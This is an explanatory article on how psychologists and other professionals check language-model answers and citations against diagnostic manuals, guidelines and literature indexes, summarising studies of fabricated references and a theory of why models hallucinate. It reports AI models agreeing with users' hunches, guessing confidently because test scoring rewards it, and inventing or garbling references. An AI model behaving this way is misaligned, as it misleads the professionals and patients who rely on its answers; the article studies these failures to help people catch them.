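# How Professionals Check AI-Generated Claims Against Established Knowledge

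## What professionals check, and against what

Psychologists, physicians, scientists and lawyers now put factual questions to language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems learn from large amounts of text how to produce likely continuations of it. Many of their answers are correct, and they read like the work of an informed colleague, but a model can make a claim or cite a journal article without looking anything up. The professional who acts on the answer remains responsible for the result. Professionals check an answer by comparing it with what their field already accepts as known. This usually takes several comparisons because an answer usually contains several kinds of claim.

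In a made-up but ordinary case, a clinical psychologist is treating a woman who has had nightmares since a car crash, no longer drives, and drinks heavily. The psychologist asks a language model whether prolonged exposure would suit her. In this therapy, the patient repeatedly and deliberately confronts the memories and situations she avoids. The model responds with one smooth paragraph, which states that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires symptoms that last more than one month and that prolonged exposure reduces those symptoms more than a waiting list does. The paragraph cites a meta-analysis for the second claim, with authors, journal, year and page numbers. It also describes the patient as a good candidate because she drinks to avoid her memories.

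That paragraph contains four claims, all stated in the same confident tone. The one-month rule is a diagnostic criterion, which anyone with the right manual can confirm in a minute. The comparison with a waiting list is a treatment effect, an average over groups of people in trials. The reference is a claim that a document with those authors and page numbers exists. The remark about the drinking concerns one woman, and the model's only information about her is what the psychologist typed.

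### How a language model produces such an answer

Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, explain to life scientists that developers build these systems in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of existing writing, its training data. That writing stops at some date, the training cutoff, and the model has no information about anything later unless somebody supplies it. In the second, developers adjust the model, typically using people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and is useful. One side effect is a tendency to agree with the user. If a psychologist mentions in her question that the drinking looks like avoidance, the model may well present her hunch as a finding.

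Neither stage gives the model a way to check a sentence against the world. The same process can produce the correct one-month rule or page numbers for an article that doesn't exist, and a reader can't reliably tell from the wording which is accurate.

Some facts are much more exposed to this than others. In a paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically that a model will produce confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations", even if its training data contain no errors at all. They treat the model as a sorter of statements: whatever it rates as probable enough counts as valid, and the rest counts as error. They then prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it missorts. Spelling follows patterns, so the sorting is easy. Birthdays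 follow none. Nothing about a person's name points to the date, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least about as large as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of all birthdays occur there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss a country's capital, which occurs thousands of times. (The bound applies to a model fresh from the first stage. Later training reduces these errors.)

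A journal reference is more like a person's birthday than a country's capital. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), classes references as arbitrary facts, which a reader who has not seen them cannot work out from a rule. By the same reasoning, a model should get the reference for a famous, often-cited trial right more often than the reference for an obscure one, and clinical questions are often about obscure trials.

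In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each chatbot gave a different title, and all the titles and years were wrong. The dissertation exists, but a librarian searching for any of those titles would not have found it. Those models are now old, and only testing can show how often a given newer one invents references.

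Kalai and his co-authors blame test scoring for models guessing instead of saying they don't know. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer for lack of reliable information). A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while an abstention scores zero, so guessing always gives the better average score. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is one half for a one-point penalty and three quarters for a three-point penalty. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three times in four, while GPT-5-mini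 often abstained and made far fewer errors. The explanation is convenient for a developer because it shifts part of the blame to the tests, and most of the authors worked at OpenAI, but the arithmetic is correct.

Many assistants now sometimes use retrieval, which means they look up documents when the user asks a question and answer from those. The model no longer has to produce the psychologist's meta-analysis from patterns in its training data, she can open the document herself, and the model can use work published after its training cutoff. But a model can retrieve a real article and misread it. Sharpton and colleagues describe such tools as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it", which seems right. With retrieval, the meta-analysis in the example very probably exists, but it may not cover prolonged exposure, or people who drink heavily. An answer can also mix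 material from retrieved documents with material from training, so a link at the end of a paragraph may not support all of it.

### What counts as established knowledge

Knowledge is established if a competent practitioner may work from it until something better replaces it, so it need not be certain. Clinical psychology has two rather different kinds of established knowledge.

Some established knowledge holds by convention. Diagnostic manuals define disorders, so they are the final authority on the wording of a criterion. The two in wide use, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, differ in places. For PTSD, the DSM-5-TR requires more than one month of symptoms and the ICD-11 at least several weeks. The ICD-11 also has a separate diagnosis of complex PTSD, which the DSM-5-TR lacks. A criterion is therefore correct only relative to a named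 manual, and an answer that blends the two can be wrong even if every part of it has a source. Test manuals have similar authority over their own tests. They contain the scoring rules and the norms, which are results from a reference sample used to interpret one person's score. Both are specific to an edition of the test.

To check claims about what treatments do, practitioners rank the evidence. Expert opinion is at the bottom, since even an excellent clinician sees a limited and unrepresentative set of patients and rarely sees what would have happened without treatment. A single randomised trial provides that comparison, but it may be small or its result may be due to chance. Systematic reviews rank higher because they use a stated method to collect all the trials on a question, often pooling the results in a meta-analysis. Practitioners usually consult practice guidelines first, because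 panels write them from systematic reviews and add a judgement about harms, costs and alternatives. This order is only a default, since a review of ten bad trials is weaker evidence than one good large trial, and a guideline can be years behind the evidence.

| Source | What it can settle | Who can look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic manuals | The criteria for a disorder | ICD-11: anyone, free online. DSM-5-TR: buyers and subscribers |
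| Test manuals and norms | How to score a test and what the score means | Mostly buyers with professional qualifications |
| Practice guidelines | Which treatments to offer, and to whom | Usually anyone, free online |
| Systematic reviews | The average effect and how certain it is | Abstracts: anyone. Full text: often subscribers only |
| Single trials | What happened to one group under one protocol | Abstracts and registry entries: anyone. Full text: varies |
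| Expert opinion | Little by itself; a starting point where trials are missing | Varies |

Paywalls limit what professionals can check. A psychologist can check a treatment recommendation from her desk for free, but to check a claim about a cut-off score she needs the manual, which she may not own. The free part of a trial report is often less useful than the rest. For example, researchers have often excluded people with alcohol dependence from trials of PTSD treatments, and such exclusions tend to appear in the methods section rather than the abstract. A retrieval system without a subscription has the same problem, so it may summarize a trial from the abstract alone.

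### The five checks

A psychologist who wants to test the answer about prolonged exposure can ask five questions of it, in this order.

1. Does the source exist? A search in a library database or on the journal's own site can expose a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist, but finding the work reveals nothing about whether the claim is true.
2. Are its details right? Comparing authors, title, year and journal with the published record catches a real work under a faulty reference, though a flawless reference can still accompany a wrong claim.
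3. Does it support the claim? Reading the relevant passage shows whether the work reports the same result for the same population, treatment and outcome, but not whether that result is correct.
4. Is it trustworthy? The method, the publisher, any retraction and the rank of the source indicate how much weight it can bear, without guaranteeing that its finding is true.
5. Does it apply to this case? Comparing the patient with the people in the study brings out differences that matter, but it cannot prove that she will respond as they did.

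Professionals check that an article exists before they assess its methods, mostly to save time. The search takes a minute or two and the reading perhaps an hour, which is wasted if the article does not exist.

A failed reference is not enough reason to drop a claim, because the claim may still be correct. If the meta-analysis in the example turns out to be invented, real reviews and guidelines still confirm that prolonged exposure outperforms a waiting list, so the psychologist needs to replace the reference but not the treatment. A real reference that doesn't support the claim is more likely to mislead. The model might cite a real meta-analysis, with every detail correct, for the claim that prolonged exposure works better than every other therapy, when the researchers had compared it only with waiting lists. A reader who stops after the second check will accept that claim. If a reasonable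 search finds neither adequate support nor refutation, the claim is unverified but may still be true.

The first four checks can't confirm the sentence about the patient's drinking, because no publication is about her. They can establish at most that some people with PTSD drink to avoid memories. To find out whether she does, the psychologist has to check the interview and the case notes, and whoever signs the report is responsible for the claim. Giving the model more of her file might produce a better-fitting answer, but it would put her confidentiality at risk. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025), which covers 528 psychologists, 13.3% of the active AI users reported entering protected health information into AI tools.

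Comparing answers from AI models can help professionals decide what to check first, but it doesn't test a claim against established knowledge. Sharpton and colleagues consider agreement between models from different providers weak evidence of accuracy, and disagreement a good sign of where to check. Asking the same model twice also has some value. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 questions twice and withhold an answer whenever the two attempts conflicted. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

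### How many psychologists this concerns

The best figures for the United States come from the American Psychological Association's 2025 Practitioner Pulse Survey. The association drew 30,000 names at random from a list of more than 126,000 licensed psychologists, and 1,742 completed the survey (Petrova, 2025, *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care*). Of these, 56% had used AI tools in their work, up from 29% a year earlier. Behavioral Health Business' *Proliferation of AI Tools Brings Increased Adoption, Skepticism Among Psychologists* (2025) puts weekly use at 14% and daily use at 8%. More than half of the users had help from AI with emails and other writing, but only 8% of users had its help with diagnosis, or between 4% and 5% of all respondents. Sixty percent of the psychologists worried about inaccurate output, up from roughly half in 2024. Random selection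 makes this survey better than most, but the response rate was 6.6%, and psychologists with strong feelings for or against AI may have been more likely to reply.

Later surveys show more use for the kind of question in the example. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, surveyed 1,077 people in January and February 2026. About 30% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, while more than a third had never done so. The most common professional purpose was finding information, acquiring knowledge and checking facts, which means a fair number of them use the language model itself as the reference work.

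Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy Practice*. They found that 54.6% had used generative AI in psychotherapy practice, and that 41.9% of those users had sought help with treatment planning. Of all respondents, 81.1% had received no professional training in using AI. The team recruited through professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the professions at large.

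The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally. Nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. Psychiatrists use AI less. *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports that most of the more than 2,000 psychiatrists who answered an American Psychiatric Association survey did not use AI in practice. The most common use was for clinical notes, at 26%.

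Psychologists who never use chatbots will probably still encounter chatbot claims through their patients. In the Swedish survey, 44.6% of respondents had patients who used generative AI for mental health purposes, and some of those patients will arrive with a diagnosis, a treatment and a reference from a chatbot.

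## Does the cited study exist? Tests of 26 models

How often a chatbot cites a study that doesn't exist depends heavily on the model and on how the user phrases the question. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, a September 2026 preprint, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked language models to supply it. The passages came from ten fields, including neurology, pharmacology and public health, but not psychiatry or psychology. Eight developers released the 26 models between March 2023 and May 2026.

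Each model had to give a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The identifier could be a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, or the article's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The team repeated the requests with two wordings and collected 24,518 usable responses.

In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was a fake they had earlier found in print. They wanted to know whether models given the same text would invent the same reference again. The models almost never did, and instead made up new titles that had little in common with the printed ones. A blacklist of known fabricated references would therefore catch very few new fabrications.

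To sort the responses, a program searched PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) and Google Scholar for every title, and a person reviewed every near match. The sorting did not use a language model.

| Outcome | What the response contained | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper and at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
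| Partial match | The title of a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | A title that none of the four indexes contains | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

The 55.4% average covers models with very different fabrication rates. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. The five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of theirs, but Mistral Small, at 71.4%, raised that figure considerably. The other four together fabricated about 24%.

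Many verifiable references still contained errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the rest. The scoring was fairly lenient, since a correct first author followed by "et al." passed. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field, rising to 31.8% for the 2026 models and 54.6% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier almost as often as Opus 4.6 (76.6% against 77.6%), but it gave the right author list for only 28.7% of those papers, against 78.7% for Opus 4.6.

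Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found the same weakness in nine smaller open models, which produced 108,000 references on computer science topics. Author names were wrong more often than any other part of the reference, whatever the citation style. When asked for fifteen references at once, every model got the author names right in fewer than 14% of them. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, so a psychologist who asks for two will probably have less to correct than one who asks for fifteen.

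If a citation includes an invented co-author, a clinician who only wants to read the paper can still find it by its title, so the error does her little harm. But if the error appears in a report she signs, a careful reader may suspect that she never opened the paper.

### When a model declines to answer

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The last column below shows this percentage for the other models from 2026.

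| Model | Verifiable | Fabricated | Declined | Fabricated, among references given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.0% | 40.2% | 0.2% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Small | 10.8% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

The answers Opus 4.8 did give were slightly less reliable than those of Opus 4.6, which answers nearly everything. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong, its answers should have been more reliable. The comparison is rough, because Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses and the models did not all receive the same passages equally often. Still, it gives no reason to trust a reference more because the model could have declined to give one.

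Whether so much abstention is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fabricated reference does. We can compare the models using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalizes wrong answers. Suppose a verifiable reference earns one point, a fabricated one loses *L* points, and anything else scores zero. Per hundred requests, Opus 4.8 then scores 34.8 − 10.2*L* and Opus 4.6 scores 77.6 − 18.5*L*. Opus 4.8 scores higher only if *L* is above about 5.2, meaning that an invented reference does more than five times as much harm as a real one does good. For a psychologist who looks up every reference, an invented one wastes only a minute or two, so Opus 4.6 is more useful because it answers more often. If she pastes references straight into a report, the harm is probably more than five times the good, which favors Opus 4.8.

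Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined in 3% or more of its responses (14.9%). Most of the remaining 24 hardly ever declined.

### Looking up a reference step by step

The psychologist can look up the meta-analysis on prolonged exposure from the earlier example as follows.

1. She resolves the identifier. A DOI goes into the search box at doi.org, and a PubMed number into PubMed's own. If nothing comes up, that is a warning, although a single mistyped digit has the same effect.
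2. She compares the title on the page that opens with the title in the reference.
3. If the titles differ, or there is no identifier, she searches for the exact title in quotation marks, first in PubMed and then in Crossref and Google Scholar. For psychology she should add APA PsycInfo, which covers journals and books that PubMed lacks.
4. Once she has found the paper, she checks the authors against the published record, all of them and in order, since the first name is the one a model is most likely to get right.
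5. She checks the journal, year, volume, issue and pages. If she has not found the paper, she opens the journal's table of contents for that volume and issue. When other articles fill those pages and the title appears nowhere, the reference is almost certainly fabricated.

A working link to a real index doesn't confirm a citation, because it may lead to a different paper. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another attached the identifier of an economics paper to a real title on immunotherapy. In both cases, the link would open a genuine article, but not the one cited. A reader who gave up after noticing the mismatch would miss that both cited studies exist and can be found by searching for their titles.

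A failed search doesn't quite prove fabrication either. Chen and colleagues had to add a second round of web searches because some real works were not yet in OpenAlex, and because a model might cite a paper's preprint when the index held the published version. Coverage also differs between indexes. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex to find 548 real works from outside biomedicine that they would have called fabricated if they had searched only PubMed.

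The lookup should come after the last edit. Topaz told the Chinese journalist Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a research crisis in biomedicine?"), that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked all of his, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out to be fake. The chatbot had added it, and he had missed it through several rounds of revision.

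### With and without web search

The researchers tested all 26 models through programming interfaces, without web search or other retrieval, so the 35.3% for recent models describes what they produce from training alone. A chatbot that searches before it answers may do much better. The request was also unusually strict, since few clinicians demand an author list and an identifier every time. Two other papers from 2026 show how much such conditions matter.

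Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, also tested models without retrieval, but through the ordinary paid websites that clinicians use, with browsing switched off. On 10 March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and prolonged seizures. They instructed the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. They found some error in 55.0% and judged 28.3% completely fabricated. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

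DeepSeek's low figure is surprising beside the 26-model study, in which the slightly later DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 43.9%. The task is one likely reason. A model that may choose any ten papers on a topic can name the famous trials, whereas a gap in a particular paragraph calls for something much more specific. The versions and interfaces differed as well, and neither study can separate these effects. Seifi and Seyfi also ran each topic only once per model. Grok-4 made no errors at all on one topic and got every reference wrong on two others, so a second run might have looked quite different. (Fabrication was rarest for blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a topic with large trials.)

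They also recorded which references came with an identifier. Of the 85 fabricated references, 54.1% had none, compared with 14.1% of the fully accurate ones. A missing identifier is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a weak one, because nearly half of the fabricated references had one. Those identifiers were usually wrong, but the raters counted three as correct, which is odd because their rule for "correct" required a real publication with the cited title and authors.

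In the paediatric surgery comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put ten questions chosen by patients' parents to five systems in April 2025, using the free public websites. Hypospadias is a birth defect of the penis that surgeons repair in early childhood. Two reviewers looked up every citation in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and finally CNKI, a Chinese database. The reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a tool built to search the medical literature. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 citations, ChatGPT-4o 5 of 33, and the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan 4 of 17.

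Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines too vaguely to look up. When Topaz and colleagues required full details from the same model, it fabricated 50.6% of its references. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but requiring a complete reference may well lead the model to invent one when it would otherwise have stayed vague. Vague mentions are safer only in that they don't look like references a reader could find.

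The test also showed that an answer can cite real studies and still give unsafe advice. Eight clinicians reviewed all 50 answers for errors that could harm a child and issued nine warnings at the highest level of severity, five of them for OpenEvidence, which had a perfect citation score. For instance, OpenEvidence recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the defect, against the European guideline. DeepSeek, which had fabricated a third of its citations, received no severe warnings. Ten questions per system are too few to rank the products, and all of the products have probably changed since April 2025.

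Retrieval doesn't completely prevent fabrication either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses given by leading commercial models and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report with citations, were fabricated. These figures aren't comparable with the others because they cover web addresses rather than journal references, but psychologists still have to open the links to check them.

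### When nobody checks

Invented references also appear in published papers. In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz's group reported an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, all in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. They automated much the same lookup the psychologist did. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, their system fetched the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the details given in the citing paper. It filtered out harmless differences, then searched for the remaining titles in the same four indexes. It classed a work found under another identifier as a reference error and a work found nowhere as fabricated.

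The system could check 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and between January and mid-February 2026 it was one in 277. In one 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references that the system could check were fabricated and credited to real urologists.

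Over the whole period, only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, whereas the models in the later test fabricated more than half of theirs. Presumably most authors don't take references from a model without search, or they notice the fakes in time, but the audit can't show which.

It also cannot show where the fabricated references came from. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the causes the researchers considered: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. The timing points to AI, because the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have got through peer review. Some references have always been impossible to match to a real title, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) takes the rate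 from before language models as a baseline and attributes only the excess to them. The unmatched share rose sharply in 2023.

The true number of fabricated references in print is probably higher than 4,046. Topaz's group tested how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated (91%), but not how many fabricated ones the system had missed. They also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. Many fakes would be in that group if published fakes resemble those in the neurocritical care test, where more than half had no identifier. The 91% implies that some 360 of the 4,046 may be real works, but that would lower the count only a little. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.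 An AI-assisted audit is hard to judge without that detail.

Fabricated references have also become more common outside biomedicine. The same group later audited 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computing and found that the share with a fabricated reference had risen from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

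Review articles, on which psychologists and guideline panels rely, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. For a psychologist, this is the most worrying detail, because even if she never uses a chatbot, she may follow a reference in a published review to a paper that doesn't exist. The review probably won't carry a warning, since publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

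Editors disagree about what that action should be. In a commentary on the letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, argued for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and would correct the rest, since 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two. His rule seems fairer to authors, but someone would have to read each paper to decide whether the fabricated references are central.

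### Automated reference checkers

Several free tools now automate parts of the lookup. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes one on the website AtomGPT.org. A language model splits the pasted reference into title, authors, journal and year. The tool then searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than two hundred million papers, for the closest real works and scores how well each field matches. The language model is gpt-oss-20b, which fabricated 89.2% of its references in the 26-model study. That matters less here because the model only splits up text it is given, and the facts come from the index. *CiteAudit* (2026) offers a similar system for whole manuscripts, together with a set of test cases that developers can use to compare such tools.

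In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers (CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, Hallucinator, HalRef and RefChecker) on documents that contained hallucinated references. The tools often gave a useful early warning, but they also made errors when extracting references from documents, handled incomplete records poorly, missed works outside their databases and gave inconsistent results. Psychologists are likely to get more false alarms than biomedical researchers because they cite many books, chapters and test manuals, which article indexes cover poorly.

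How likely a checker's warning is to be right depends on where the references came from. Fabricated references are so rare in published papers that a checker that wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand would have produced about 97,000 false alarms in the *Lancet* audit, against some 4,000 fabricated references found. In a list straight from a model without web search, a quarter or more of the references may be fabricated, and most warnings will be right. A psychologist with ten such references can run them through a checker in a minute and then look up the flagged ones by hand, starting with the title. The references that pass most likely exist, but she still has to read them.

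## Where research is thin: AI reviews of three mental disorders

The topic of a question also affects how many references a model fabricates, even within mental health. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) chose three disorders with different amounts of published research. Major depressive disorder has a very large literature. Binge eating disorder, in which people repeatedly eat large amounts and feel unable to stop, has a medium-sized one. Body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that other people hardly notice, has the smallest.

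In June 2025 the team asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, for two literature reviews on each disorder. One was a general overview of causes, costs to society and treatments, and the other was a specialised review of digital interventions, such as online therapy programmes. More than 100 trials have tested digital interventions for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. The team ran each prompt in a new session with no chat history, and asked for about 2,000 words with at least 20 peer-reviewed citations. They searched for every citation in up to five databases and search engines, and looked through the journal issue if they still couldn't find the work.

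GPT-4o gave 176 citations and fabricated 35 of them (19.9%). The middle columns show the fabricated citations, and the last column shows how many of the real ones had no errors.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both | Real citations without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
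| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

A psychologist could have used 60% of the depression citations exactly as GPT-4o wrote them, but only 21% of those on body dysmorphic disorder.

The amount of existing research doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4o fabricated citations about equally often for binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder, although the second has the smaller literature. The specialised review on body dysmorphic disorder, which should have been the worst of the six if only the amount of research mattered, had a lower fabrication rate than the general review on the same disorder. Its real citations were also more often free of errors (7 of 13, against 3 of 21). GPT-4o gave only 17 of the 20 citations requested for that review, so perhaps it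 padded the list less.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. Four fabrications in 17 citations are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 47%, and 11 in 24 with a rate from about 28% to 65%. These ranges are too narrow because they treat each citation as independent. The team ran each prompt only once, so the study compares just six texts. The overall difference between general and specialised reviews (17% against 24%) wasn't statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between depression and the other two disorders is much stronger.

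OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The pattern is more useful, if it holds for other models.

### What the rates mean for a list of ten

Suppose a psychologist asks for ten references, and each independently has the same chance *p* of being fabricated. The chance that at least one is fabricated is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This is about 45% at the 5.9% rate for depression and about 99.8% at the 45.8% rate for digital treatments of binge eating. On average, the depression list would contain 0.6 fabricated references and the binge eating list 4.6. She therefore has to look up the references on both topics, but on binge eating, where research is thin, she should also plan to replace nearly half of them.

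Real errors aren't independent. For *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, researchers asked ChatGPT for references on 15 topics in treating broken bones, and it listed the same review under more than half of them. That review was one of only four articles it cited without error.

The figures in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* show the clustering of errors. Five graders gave the model 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references, about eight per query, of which 49.3% were entirely correct. If errors were independent, only about 0.4% of lists of eight would be flawless, whereas 8% of the actual lists were. Lists shorter than eight may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

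If fabrications cluster in the same way, a list is less likely to contain any than the formula implies, so the 45% for depression is probably too high. Clustering also means that finding one fabricated reference is a reason to check the rest of the list more carefully.

### The pattern in other models and fields

No one appears to have repeated the three-disorder comparison with a newer model, but other studies have found similar differences between topics. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models hallucinated 26.6% of references on artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the gap to AI researchers putting most of their work online for free, while structural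 engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

These rates are too high, because Naser counted a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a real one. With a looser match, the rate for Haiku 4.5 fell from 56.8% to 22.8%. The ranking of the fields is more believable than the percentages, though strict matching could distort the ranking too if models garble titles more in some fields than in others.

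In the neurocritical care test, Seifi and Seyfi found pooled fabrication rates from 6.7% for blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage to 50% for multimodal monitoring, which combines several kinds of brain sensor. But the three models didn't fail on the same topics. Dangerously high pressure inside the skull was the only topic on which Grok-4 made no errors, but it was GPT-5.3's worst, with seven of ten references fabricated. Some of this must be luck, but a psychologist can't assume that a topic is safe with one model because another handled it well.

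Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether AI models make fewer errors about highly cited works. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) checked 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1. The more often other papers had cited a work, the more accurately the model reproduced its details, and above about 1,000 citations it reproduced them nearly word for word. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), however, citation counts were almost the same for hallucinated and correct answers.

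The findings may conflict because the tasks differed. The first group asked for references, while the second asked questions about the papers. The many papers that cite a famous trial all repeat its title and authors, but few repeat its dropout rate. A model may therefore cite a well-known depression trial correctly and still get its results wrong.

### Why a gap produces a confident answer

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

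Their theory bases the minimum error rate on the facts that appear only once in the data, because these indicate how many facts the data lack altogether. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. The model won't necessarily get the once-seen facts themselves wrong, since it may have memorised them.

Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention from the same sources will be of someone whose birthday hasn't appeared yet. A model that imitates its sources will also make about a fifth of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

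The full result allows for a few corrections. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*s* is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if the answers it rates as likely make up the same share of its output as of the training text. For *s* = 0.20, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum drops to about 8%, so the bound is informative only for large amounts of data.

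Nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate in general, because *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes an artificial model that is calibrated and errs at a rate close to the share of missing facts. The theory also has some experimental support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination changed with the share of new facts in the training data, as predicted.

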